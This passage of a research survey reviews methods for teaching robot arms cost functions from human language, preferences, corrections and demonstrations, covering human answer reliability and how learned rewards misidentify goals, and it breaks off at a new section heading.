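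The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so systems with one kind of edit predictably fail when a scenario needs another. The comparison with the single request is more informative because that method could in principle make any edit. Its results were erratic, and it did worst on the simplest scenario, where it only had to add one feature. Splitting the job into small questions seems to make the language model more dependable.

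Further tests used a simulated seven-joint arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Each sequence had five stages, and the scene changed between them. The coffee sequence shows how a wrong list can go unnoticed:

1. The user sees only a bowl, wrongly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it. The robot adds the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. The robot adds the laptop.
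3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, so one feature pulls the arm in and the other pushes it away. The user says to ignore the bowl, and the robot removes it.
4. A phone lies next to the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the user is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for the phone.
5. Someone takes the laptop away, and the arm carries the coffee over the phone. The user complains, and the robot extends the laptop feature to all electronics.

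In these tests, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two remarks and kept it as the scene changed. The alternatives needed more remarks and got worse over time, because they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then worked through such sequences in their own words, using FLEX, ALGAE and Mask-From-Exhaustive. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding their intent, and significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task and for avoiding unintended changes. Differences in ease of use were not significant. The experimenters assigned the preference and showed participants the goal trajectory, as in most of the studies of corrections.

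Participants watched the robot only in simulation, partly because some of the alternatives made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' remarks with demonstrations experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. This suggests FLEX can handle ordinary wording, but nobody has yet used the method to correct a real arm, watched it respond and corrected it again.

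The strict division between words and demonstrations also discards information. Suppose the coffee robot takes detour B and its owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop." The owner wants something like the wide detour C, which requires a laptop weight above 7. FLEX finds that the laptop is already on the list and ignores what the remark implies about its weight, so the owner has to demonstrate the wider route. The researchers tested only slow movements with rigid objects, and they expect some features of faster tasks or soft materials to be hard to put into words.

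### Naming criteria while comparing videos

People often notice what matters to them only when they see two attempts side by side. A robot serving toast might pick it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use a spatula and drop it. Someone asked which attempt is better overall must weigh hygiene against success, and one cannot tell from their answer how they weighed the two. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their criteria and choose the better video on each one. If a person calls two videos equal, the program drops that comparison.

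A single reward model, built on a pretrained network that handles images and text, learns from all the answers. It takes a video and a criterion in words, l, and gives the video a score r for that criterion:

P(ξᵢ beats ξⱼ on l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(ξᵢ, l) − r(ξⱼ, l)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a separate comparison for each criterion. Because the criterion is ordinary text, answers about "speed" can also help the model score videos for "fast".

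Torne and colleagues use these scores to train a policy, whereas a classical planner would use them to search for a trajectory. They train the policy on the recorded attempts, good and bad, and include each attempt's scores in the instructions. An instruction might read "put the cube in the bowl", followed by a score of 2.0 for the orange bowl and −0.5 for the blue one. The scores are in standard deviations from the average attempt, so 2.0 means an unusually good attempt. When the robot is in use, a person can ask for high scores on the criteria they care about and change the request without retraining the policy. The researchers can also record the new policy's attempts, collect more comparisons and repeat the process.

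They tested the method on four tasks with a real arm, with 20 attempts per task. The table shows average success.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitation plus the robot's own successes | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall choice per pair, same pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
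| One overall choice per pair, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Freeform preferences | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The fourth row matters most because it shows what happened when the researchers collected many more overall choices to make up for the extra answers that separate criteria provide. Success hardly improved, so the gain seems to come from keeping the criteria separate. Separate criteria also let the robot combine behaviours it had never seen together in a simulated task. Its training data included fast and slow placements of a nut on a left peg, but only slow ones on the right. It learned to place the nut on the right peg in 253 time steps on average, compared with 396 for a robot trained on overall choices.

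For the toast task, people wrote 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics, such as hygiene and quality of plating. Giving a label took a little over half as long as making an overall choice, because the time spent watching a pair was spread across several labels. But people gave about five labels per pair, so labeling a pair took roughly 2.7 times as long as making an overall choice.

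For the table-setting and cube tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance, so those results show that separate criteria help but are little evidence of whether people can come up with good ones. The finished policy also accepts only the criteria it trained with. If the owner of a trained robot starts to worry about a phone, the researchers would have to retrain the policy, whereas FLEX can add the phone to its list after one remark.

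### When the language model guesses wrong

FLEX depends on a language model's guess about what a person meant, which could replace the designer's wrong assumptions with the model's. The researchers ran each operation on its own 105 times and compared the result with the edit they expected. ADD was wrong in 8.6 percent of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7 percent and MASK in 3.8 percent. If the errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. FLEX's rewards in the grid tests were nearly perfect, so many of these errors may do little harm. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably make fewer errors.

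If the model wrongly extends a remark about a laptop to a waterproof phone, the arm takes a longer route than necessary. Wrongly removing the laptop from the list is worse, because the arm may then spill coffee on the laptop. A cautious system could therefore generalize freely but ask before it removes anything.

Some preferences are impossible to guess from general knowledge, so a better model would not fix every wrong guess. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the method works for widely held preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive ones. Its user study did not test the second kind, because participants had to teach the robot sensible preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Someone who wants their coffee near the laptop, because they drink it there, might get very different results.

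Demonstrations can correct some wrong guesses, but only if the features on the list can express the correction. If the model adds an irrelevant feature, demonstrations can teach the robot to give it a weight near 0. But if the model merges the laptop and the waterproof phone into "electronics", a single weight covers both. An owner who guides the cup close to the phone and far from the laptop then demonstrates a preference that no weight on that feature can express. Estimating β might reveal the conflict, but FLEX does not do this.

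Showing people the list would be simpler. FLEX's features have names, and most owners could read "closeness to electronics" and object that their phone is waterproof. Participants in the study saw only how the robot moved, and the fourth stage of the coffee sequence shows that a robot with the wrong list can still move in a way that looks right.

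## How well people answer: accuracy, attention and effort

Every interface for teaching a robot treats what people do as evidence about a cost function, so the results depend on how well people answer. The noisy choice model treats people's mistakes as random. But people also make mistakes that do not average out over many questions, because they get tired, overlook things and judge by criteria that the model leaves out.

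### How often people contradict themselves

One way to measure reliability is to ask the same question twice. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) did this with 42 people who compared videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw ten of them again. The half who used an ordinary interface, with two videos side by side, repeated their earlier answer 79 percent of the time on average.

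If every answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, 79 percent agreement means about 12 percent of answers are wrong, since two answers match when both are right or both are wrong (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79). That is close to the 10 percent that Wilde and colleagues assumed for their simulated users. The estimate is rough, partly because the interface also allowed ties, and it doesn't count errors that a person repeats both times.

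Reliability may be lower for other kinds of question. *InterSocialBench* (2026) used written scenarios about how a companion robot should behave, and people's top choices matched on only 43 of 99 repeated questions. Each person repeated just one question, so the result doesn't show whether the mismatches came from carelessness or a change of mind. Social behaviour described in words may also be harder to judge than a visible motion.

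The noisy choice model predicts that contradictions are most common when two options are close. That is plausible, but Lyu and colleagues did not report whether the contradictory answers in their study involved similar videos.

Most of the evidence on long sessions comes from participants' comments. In a preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues, 12 people compared 36 pairs in about 15 minutes, and three of them already described boredom and mental exhaustion. One called the work "incredibly tedious". In the main study, people spent less time on each pair as the session went on. The researchers attribute this to practice, but people would also have sped up if they had stopped looking carefully. The repeated pairs came at regular intervals, so the researchers could have checked whether consistency fell over time, but they published only an average for each group.

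### What people judge when they choose

The standard model assumes that people compare the total reward, or total cost, of what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people mostly judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible behaviour. For a short clip of a predictable motion, in terms of cost:

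regret = cost during the clip + lowest cost of finishing from where it ends − lowest cost of the task from where it began

Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a laptop weight of 2, so the best route from the start is the detour B, with a cost of 1.7. One clip shows the arm heading straight for the laptop and ends before the arm reaches it. The cost so far is 0.4, but finishing from there would add at least 1.6. Another clip shows the beginning of the detour, with a cost of 0.6 so far and 1.1 still to come. The first clip is better by cost so far, but worse by regret, because its regret is 0.4 + 1.6 − 1.7 = 0.3, while the detour's is 0. Most owners would probably prefer the detour, because they can see where the arm is heading in the first clip.

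The two models make the same predictions when both trajectories are complete and have the same start, because nothing is left to finish. So the difference matters little for queries that show whole routes, but it matters for short clips like those Christiano and colleagues used to teach a backflip.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching Mechanical Turk participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. They scored each model by its prediction loss, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. The regret model predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the total reward model.

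The regret model describes people's answers better, but neither model predicts them well. A loss of 0.57 means that the model assigned a typical probability of only about 57 percent to the answers people chose. Ties account for part of this loss, because no model can have a loss below 0.69 on them. When the researchers learned rewards from small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. Both models led to near-optimal driving when the sets were large.

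Choices based on total reward can also fail to distinguish rewards that lead to different behavior. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding 2 points to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between their totals, so people's answers stay the same. But adding 2 points can turn a loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1 point. With the loss, a robot does best by reaching its goal quickly, while with the gain it does best by never arriving. Choices based on regret do distinguish these rewards. If people judge by regret and a program assumes total reward, it treats the quality of a decision as the reward earned. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

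Researchers can also change how people answer so that their answers fit the program's model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards each model, compared with a group without this help.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
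|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the figures is impractical outside an experiment, because a program that could calculate them would already know the reward. Training is feasible but tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards, which may be why their training did not carry over to the new game. A closer fit also did not guarantee a better result. People trained in total reward gave answers that led to worse learned rewards than untrained people's answers did, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguity of total reward.

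Rewording the question takes little effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". If the coffee arm swings a full cup over the laptop and happens not to spill, someone thinking about outcomes may approve, while someone thinking about decisions will not. An interface should therefore at least make clear which judgement people should give. However, the experimenters supplied the reward, so the study can't show whether training or rewording would move people away from their own preferences.

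Interviews by Lyu and colleagues suggest another way in which a linear cost may not match how people choose. Most of the 12 people in the preliminary study ranked their criteria, with safety or efficiency at the top. One person in the main study considered minor features, such as power use, only when the important ones did not distinguish the videos. In a linear cost, by contrast, a large enough saving in power can outweigh a collision. A very large weight on safety approximates a strict ranking, but answers based on such a ranking provide little information about how to trade the criteria off.

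### What people overlook

People cannot take a difference into account if they have not noticed it. Lyu and colleagues went through a list of 11 features with the 21 people who had used the ordinary interface. All 21 had noticed collisions, but 18 had overlooked power use, 14 the force of contact, and 8 the angle between the gripper and the can. Force and power are invisible on video, so people could not have noticed them by watching more closely.

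People also begin comparing before they know what is normal for the robot. One participant first treated knocking over a can as a serious failure, but cared less after seeing that the robot could still pick it up. Others couldn't judge whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were. A person's early and late answers may therefore reflect different standards, but most learning programs fit one fixed set of weights to all of them.

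FARPLS, the interface that Lyu and colleagues designed, addresses these problems in four ways:

- It groups trajectories by their features and begins with pairs from different groups, so that people see the range of behaviour early.
- Buttons jump to important moments, such as collisions or the can's highest point.
- Charts show how each trajectory's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the collection.
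- After every ten or so pairs, the program repeats an earlier one and then displays either praise for consistency or a suggestion to rest.

The other 21 participants used this interface.

| Average per person | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Ease of establishing criteria (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
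| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in answers (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

All the differences were significant except those in mental effort and confidence. By the earlier calculation, 89 percent agreement corresponds to about 6 percent wrong answers, half as many as with the ordinary interface, but people took 39 percent longer.

The gain in consistency may overstate the gain in quality. Only the FARPLS group received messages about consistency, which gave them a reason to remember and repeat their answers. The charts also highlighted whatever was unusual, whether or not it mattered, so people may have repeated an answer because the same chart drew their attention both times. The researchers had too few answers to train a reward model and test whether the robot would learn more. They suggest that users of the ordinary interface were overconfident,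 since those users felt about as sure as the FARPLS group but were less consistent. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not compare each person's confidence with that person's consistency.

The viewpoint can change answers too. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge how a wheeled robot drove past a person. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the person's position. Their answers in any two views matched only 67 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

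Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement. But when people changed their minds, they tended to favour shorter, more direct routes in the videos and, in virtual reality, routes that left more room around the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this pattern for statistical significance, but the robots trained on the answers differed in a similar way. The closest the robot trained on virtual-reality answers came to the person averaged 1.33 metres, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on answers from the view from above. A distance that looks reasonable from above may feel too close to someone standing next to the robot.

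Participants were more confident in their judgements in virtual reality than with either kind of video, and 81 percent ranked it the most useful. This doesn't show that their answers were more accurate, because nobody compared them with how people react to a real robot.

### Telling inattention from indifference

Limited attention also affects demonstrations. Suppose someone guides the coffee arm across the desk ten times, always holding the cup upright but passing the laptop at anything from 5 to 40 centimetres. A standard learning program would give little weight to distance from the laptop, but the person may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

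Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving every feature its own reliability. In terms of cost:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is 0, the weight wᵢ drops out of the formula, so every value of it explains the demonstrations equally well. The feature is then underspecified. To find such features, the program goes through these steps:

1. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.
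2. The program measures how much each remaining feature varies from one demonstration to the next.
3. It compares this variance with simulated demonstrations, in some of which the demonstrator cared about the feature and in others ignored it.
4. It picks the set of ignored features that best explains the variances.

For example, suppose a person was equally likely beforehand to ignore the laptop or care about it. If the variance in their distance from the laptop is four times as likely for simulated demonstrators who ignored it as for those who cared, the probability that the person ignored it is 80 percent. The robot still has to ask whether they were indifferent or distracted, because the variance doesn't show which.

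In the first study, the robot asked for more demonstrations. Twelve people with moderate robot experience guided a real arm that carried a mug. Before demonstrating, they either received no guidance, watched the robot perform the task based on what it had learned so far, or read a message naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best test trajectories. The message led to an average gain of 0.021, while the other two conditions led to losses of 0.018 and 0.016.

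These changes are small, and the gain depended on how the program interpreted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the program used a higher β for it, on the assumption that the person had concentrated on that feature. Without this adjustment, demonstrations given after a message made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from the program having information about what the person was trying to show.

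The message did change what people demonstrated, though. Those who received it concentrated on the feature it named and let the others vary more, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But the message did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred the message, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching the robot said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which is essentially a correction.

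### Asking about what the person missed

Requesting more demonstrations means returning to the task that people found difficult. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask preference queries instead. A robot that has learned from incomplete demonstrations starts with false beliefs, and would normally spend its first questions undoing them. Their method edits those beliefs before the first question. It approximates the posterior with a normal distribution and treats each group of features differently:

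| Features | Example | Belief about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Cup tilt | Kept as learned |
| Underspecified | Distance to the laptop | All values equally likely |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Close to 0 |

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop. A program that maximises information gain will therefore pick trajectories that differ in their distance from it, without a special rule. The interface can also display a message asking the person to focus on this distance. The program then treats the answer as if the person had ignored everything else.

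In simulations, resetting the beliefs improved the robot's results by 13 percent after five questions, compared with standard active preference learning. But when the program wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified, it discarded what it had learned and started from a worse position.

Twelve people tested the reset and the message, separately and together, on a simulated arm carrying a mug. Each person answered 80 queries, ten for each of two tasks under all four conditions. Both aids significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The message also made questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Average workload on a 100-point scale was about 17 with the message and 25 without it. The reset made no difference to workload, which makes sense because participants could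 not see it.

Even so, participants did not significantly prefer the message. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features personally. The simulations showed a related weakness. With one underspecified feature, robots that kept directing attention to it learned quickly at first and then got worse. Answers about laptop distance alone show that farther is better, but not how much cup tilt is acceptable in exchange for more distance. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

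The study tested the aids under favourable conditions. A simulated demonstrator produced the incomplete demonstrations, and the researchers gave the program the correct list of underspecified features. The study leaves open how well the whole process works when a person gives the demonstrations and the program has to identify those features itself.

### How much work each kind of feedback takes

Merker and colleagues also compared workload between people who answered queries after a message and people in the earlier study who guided the real arm after a message.

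| Average workload, from 0 to 100 | Choosing | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

The difference in physical demand was significant, as expected when one group pressed buttons and the other moved a robot. The overall difference was not significant, but with 12 people in each group, that is weak evidence that the two methods are equally tiring. The results are compatible with choosing being anywhere from about 4 points more work than demonstrating to 18 points less. The researchers also did not assign people to the two groups at random, and people gave different amounts of feedback, with ten choices per task in one study and three demonstrations in the other.

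Choosing may not save time, even if it takes less physical effort than demonstrating. Demonstrations after a message lasted about 17 seconds each, so three took about 50 seconds, not counting preparation. People using Lyu and colleagues' ordinary interface needed about 12 seconds per pair, so ten choices would take about two minutes. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

Letting people explore has a similar trade-off. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot, using one interface to answer queries and another to browse possible behaviours and try out promising ones. A trial took 9 seconds on average and a query took 27, but people made about 73 trials and answered only 15 queries, so exploring took longer in total (654 seconds, compared with 415 for queries). Some of the extra time went into learning what the robot could do,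 which could help people who do not yet know what to ask for.

Effort also depends on which questions the program asks. Participants in Tung and colleagues' study found CRED's queries less mentally demanding than the alternatives. A comparison between choices and demonstrations therefore partly measures how well the researchers designed each interface. None of these studies had the same people use demonstrations, corrections and choices for the same task, which would be the most direct way to compare them.

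The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of about 23 in Lyu and colleagues' main study, 24 in Merker and colleagues' query study and 25 in de Heuvel and colleagues' study. For an older person with arthritis, or someone who can't lift an arm, the difference in physical demand could determine whether they can teach the robot at all. Someone with poor eyesight might find it harder to compare two similar videos than to push the robot. These studies do not show how large either effect would be.

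### Conveying a goal and knowing one

Experimenters can measure accuracy only if they know the right answer, so they usually give it to participants. Merker and colleagues listed four goals for carrying the mug and repeated them before each condition. In the user study of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, participants could replay the goal motion as often as they liked while typing their remarks. Such studies test whether people can convey a goal they have been given. An owner with a new robot must also work out the goal, and may change it after seeing what the robot can do, as Lyu and colleagues' participants did.

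When people answer according to their own preferences, researchers can usually measure only how consistent their answers are. Lyu et al. and de Heuvel et al. both measured this and found a good deal of disagreement among each person's own answers. Some of this disagreement may arise because people were still forming their preferences, in which case no fixed set of weights would be correct.

Simulated users are easier to learn from than people because they have exact weights and make independent mistakes. If each answer has an independent 12 percent chance of being wrong, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 4 percent. But a person who can't see how hard the gripper presses will make the same mistake all three times, and the repeated answers will increase the robot's confidence in the wrong weights.

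Bıyık and colleagues asked people to compare the trajectories the robot had learned. This method needs no assigned goal, but it still depends on what the same people notice. Someone who overlooked the force of contact while teaching the robot will probably overlook it again when judging the result.

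## What learned cost functions still get wrong

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues that human preferences are too hard to translate into a formula by hand, so programs should learn them. With interfaces for choices, corrections and remarks, users don't have to write a formula, but the designer still makes at least four decisions that limit what the robot can learn.

| The designer decides | Example for the coffee robot | What can go wrong |
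|---|---|---|
| Which features the robot has | Length and closeness to the laptop | A push away from a phone changes the laptop weight |
| How to interpret people's answers | The noisy choice model with β = 10 | One mistaken answer almost rules out the right weight |
| Which trajectories people see | Routes A, B and C, all with the cup upright | The answers reveal nothing about how much a tipped cup matters |
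| What the planner may never do | Pass through the desk | If collisions are only a cost, a strong preference can outweigh them |

To interpret an answer, a robot also has to assume what else the person could have done. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a laptop weight of 10 but guides the arm along detour B because they can't reach far enough for the wide detour C. A robot that assumes all three routes were possible will wrongly conclude that the weight is below 7. If it knew that C was out of reach, it would correctly conclude only that the weight is above 0.71. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* examines this error by comparing what a simulated robot learns from the same behaviour when it assumes the right set of options and when it assumes the wrong one.

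### A coincidence that fits the answers

A learned reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still produce terrible behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with three simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of motions, which ranged from expert to completely random. A small neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, and the researchers then trained a robot on the learned reward.

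| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most motions in the training data approached the patient's mouth from the front. While the spoon is in front of the face, moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth, so a reward for either one ranks the motions equally well. But the reward for moving towards the back of the head keeps rising after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and sometimes behind it.

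The learned reward gave this behaviour 277 points on average, compared with 124 for a robot that fed the patient properly, so poor training of the robot was not the cause.

Removing irrelevant measurements helped in some tasks. The reaching robot had learned to spin its arm because fast rotation correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data. It did much better once the network no longer received the joint speeds and other measurements unrelated to the task. Removing measurements did not help with feeding, because the network needed the misleading one, the spoon's position. In the scratching task, the network had all the relevant measurements but could not combine them to recognize a scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

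Collecting more comparisons did not reliably fix the problem. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 60 percent, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1 percent. Performance remained poor even when the researchers added comparisons of the robot's latest motions over 50 rounds. The larger sets of comparisons did lead to a roughly correct reward for a simulated runner whose true reward depended mostly on speed.

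A linear cost with a few well-chosen features makes such coincidences less likely, but they can still occur. If a lamp always stands next to the laptop, every route that avoids one avoids the other, and the coffee robot's owner could be protecting either. A robot that keeps a full posterior will remain unsure which weight is high, as long as its features include both objects. Tung and colleagues' CRED could move the lamp in a simulated scene, and one or two choices by the owner would then settle the question.

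The problem persists in later work. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Merker and colleagues' filter for irrelevant features might have stopped the arm from spinning, but it would not have prevented the error with the spoon, because the spoon's position is relevant.

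### Training a new robot on the same reward

Researchers often judge a learned reward by how well the robot trained alongside it performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a harder test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, freezing the finished reward and training a new robot on it from scratch.

One task was to make a simulated two-legged robot run. The program alternated between training the runner and collecting comparisons between clips of its latest motions. When the runner trained longer between comparisons, with the total number of comparisons unchanged, it ended up faster, but new runners trained on the final learned reward did worse. This is probably because a well-trained runner produces mostly clips of good running, so the comparisons contain little information about how to rank the clumsy motions of a beginner.

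In another task, a robot moved around a grid with two rooms and earned points for staying in the inner one. The original robot rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons hardly covered it, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident. Some new robots trained on the network's rewards pursued these false rewards and earned almost no points. Averaging five networks trained on different samples of the comparisons partly cancelled out the accidental rewards, and every new robot then did at least as well as the original.

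These were simple simulations with computer-generated answers, and more training between comparisons did not cause the same problem in the grid. Still, the test is especially relevant to motion planning because a planner has no learned behavior to keep it close to familiar motions. It searches from scratch for the lowest-cost trajectory at each new desk, so it will find any unfamiliar motion to which the learned cost function assigns too low a cost.

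### Too few examples of bad behaviour

Recent work on real robots also suggests that examples of good behaviour are not enough. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. They compared the models' rankings with those of human evaluators who had watched real robots attempt the same tasks. The rankings matched on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 percent for using tools. Guessing would match on 50 percent.

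The models tended to reward visible progress. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the score as the lid approached the table. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to robot datasets having too few failures, which researchers often filter out because most robots learn by imitating successes.

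To test this explanation, they gave one of the models examples of failure before it scored new videos:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little difference.
- Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, where failures are easy to see.
- Descriptions, videos and moment-by-moment scores improved it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use.

The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the gain may be smaller for a task whose failures nobody has recorded. The models also had to judge many tasks for people in general, which is harder than learning one owner's preferences about a cup.

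However, the same gap can arise in an interface for a single user. If every route the coffee robot shows keeps the cup upright, the robot can't learn how much the owner cares about tilt, no matter how many comparisons the owner answers. CRED focuses on trajectories that somebody could plausibly want, which makes its questions sensible but may leave out the motions that people would reject most strongly.

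Adding bad motions to the training data is not enough either. Tien and colleagues included completely random motions, and their feeding robot still learned the wrong reward. It needed examples of one particular mistake, a spoon behind the head, and nobody had a reason to look for that mistake before the robot made it.

One objection is that the robot could instead measure its own uncertainty and avoid motions it has no information about. McKinney and colleagues provide some evidence for a related idea, since averaging networks reduced the false rewards in the unfamiliar room. Tian and colleagues reply that when a reward model has only good examples, it is very hard to estimate how often it rates bad motions as good. Another objection is that the models lack information about touch and force, but the human evaluators lacked it too and still noticed the failures.

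### How to tell whether the robot has learned

When the user is simulated, researchers know the true weights. They can measure the robot's success by comparing the learned weights with the true ones, usually by alignment, or by comparing the trajectories that the two sets of weights produce. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) show in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that both measures can be misleading.

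On the coffee robot's original desk, laptop weights of 0.7 and 0.75 lead to different routes even though their alignment is over 0.99, while weights of 1 and 6 lead to the same route as each other with an alignment of only 0.81. The two routes in the first case are nearly tied, so choosing the wrong one adds just 0.01 to the cost.

The difference can be larger, as in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example of a vehicle that drives along smooth curves and has to balance the length of its path against jerkiness. The user gives both features a weight of 0.5. The table compares two estimates that are equally close to these weights, on trips to two destinations.

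| Estimated weights (length, jerkiness) | Alignment | Extra cost, first trip | Extra cost, second trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment cannot distinguish the two estimates. Judging by the first trip alone, researchers would pick the estimate that does worse on the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that there is no general limit to either error. However close the alignment is to 1, the extra cost can be arbitrarily large unless the weights match exactly, and near-perfect results in one scene guarantee nothing in another. These are worst cases. For two sets of weights w and w′ on the same scale, with best trajectories ξ and ξ′, the extra cost is at most

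(w − w′) · (φ(ξ′) − φ(ξ))

A small error in the weights can therefore have serious consequences only if the two trajectories have very different features, and on a desk there is a limit to how different they can be.

The researchers also compared random sets of weights in simulations of navigation, driving and serving drinks. The average correlation between alignment and the robot's reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. Rewards in one scene predicted rewards in another fairly well for serving drinks (a correlation of 0.80), but poorly for navigation (0.44) and driving (0.48). Because the weights were random instead of learned, many were far from the true ones, and the correlations might be different among good estimates.

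How much to rely on earlier results depends on what the studies measured. The simulations by Sadigh and by Dennler and colleagues measured alignment, which shows how accurately a method learns the cost function's weights but not how well the robot would move. Ratner and colleagues measured regret in new environments, which is closer to what a user would notice. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several scenes, possibly chosen to be difficult.

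When a reward is learned from real people, there are no true weights to compare it with. Researchers can instead check how well it predicts further answers, but *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that the usual score for this has no direct interpretation and is better suited to comparing methods. The feeding robot's reward would have passed this check with 98 percent accuracy.

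Other tools compare or inspect rewards directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards without training a robot. A small distance from the true reward predicts low regret, but the result depends on which motions researchers use for the comparison. In one of Tien and colleagues' feeding experiments, a reward learned from noisy answers seemed closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers when compared on the training motions (EPIC distances of 0.136 and 0.165). On the motions the trained robots made, it was further away (0.164 and 0.130). Tien and colleagues found the error with the spoon by checking which measurements the network responded to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, which explores similar techniques, warns that such checks may miss problems and give engineers a false sense of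 security.

### One cost function for many people

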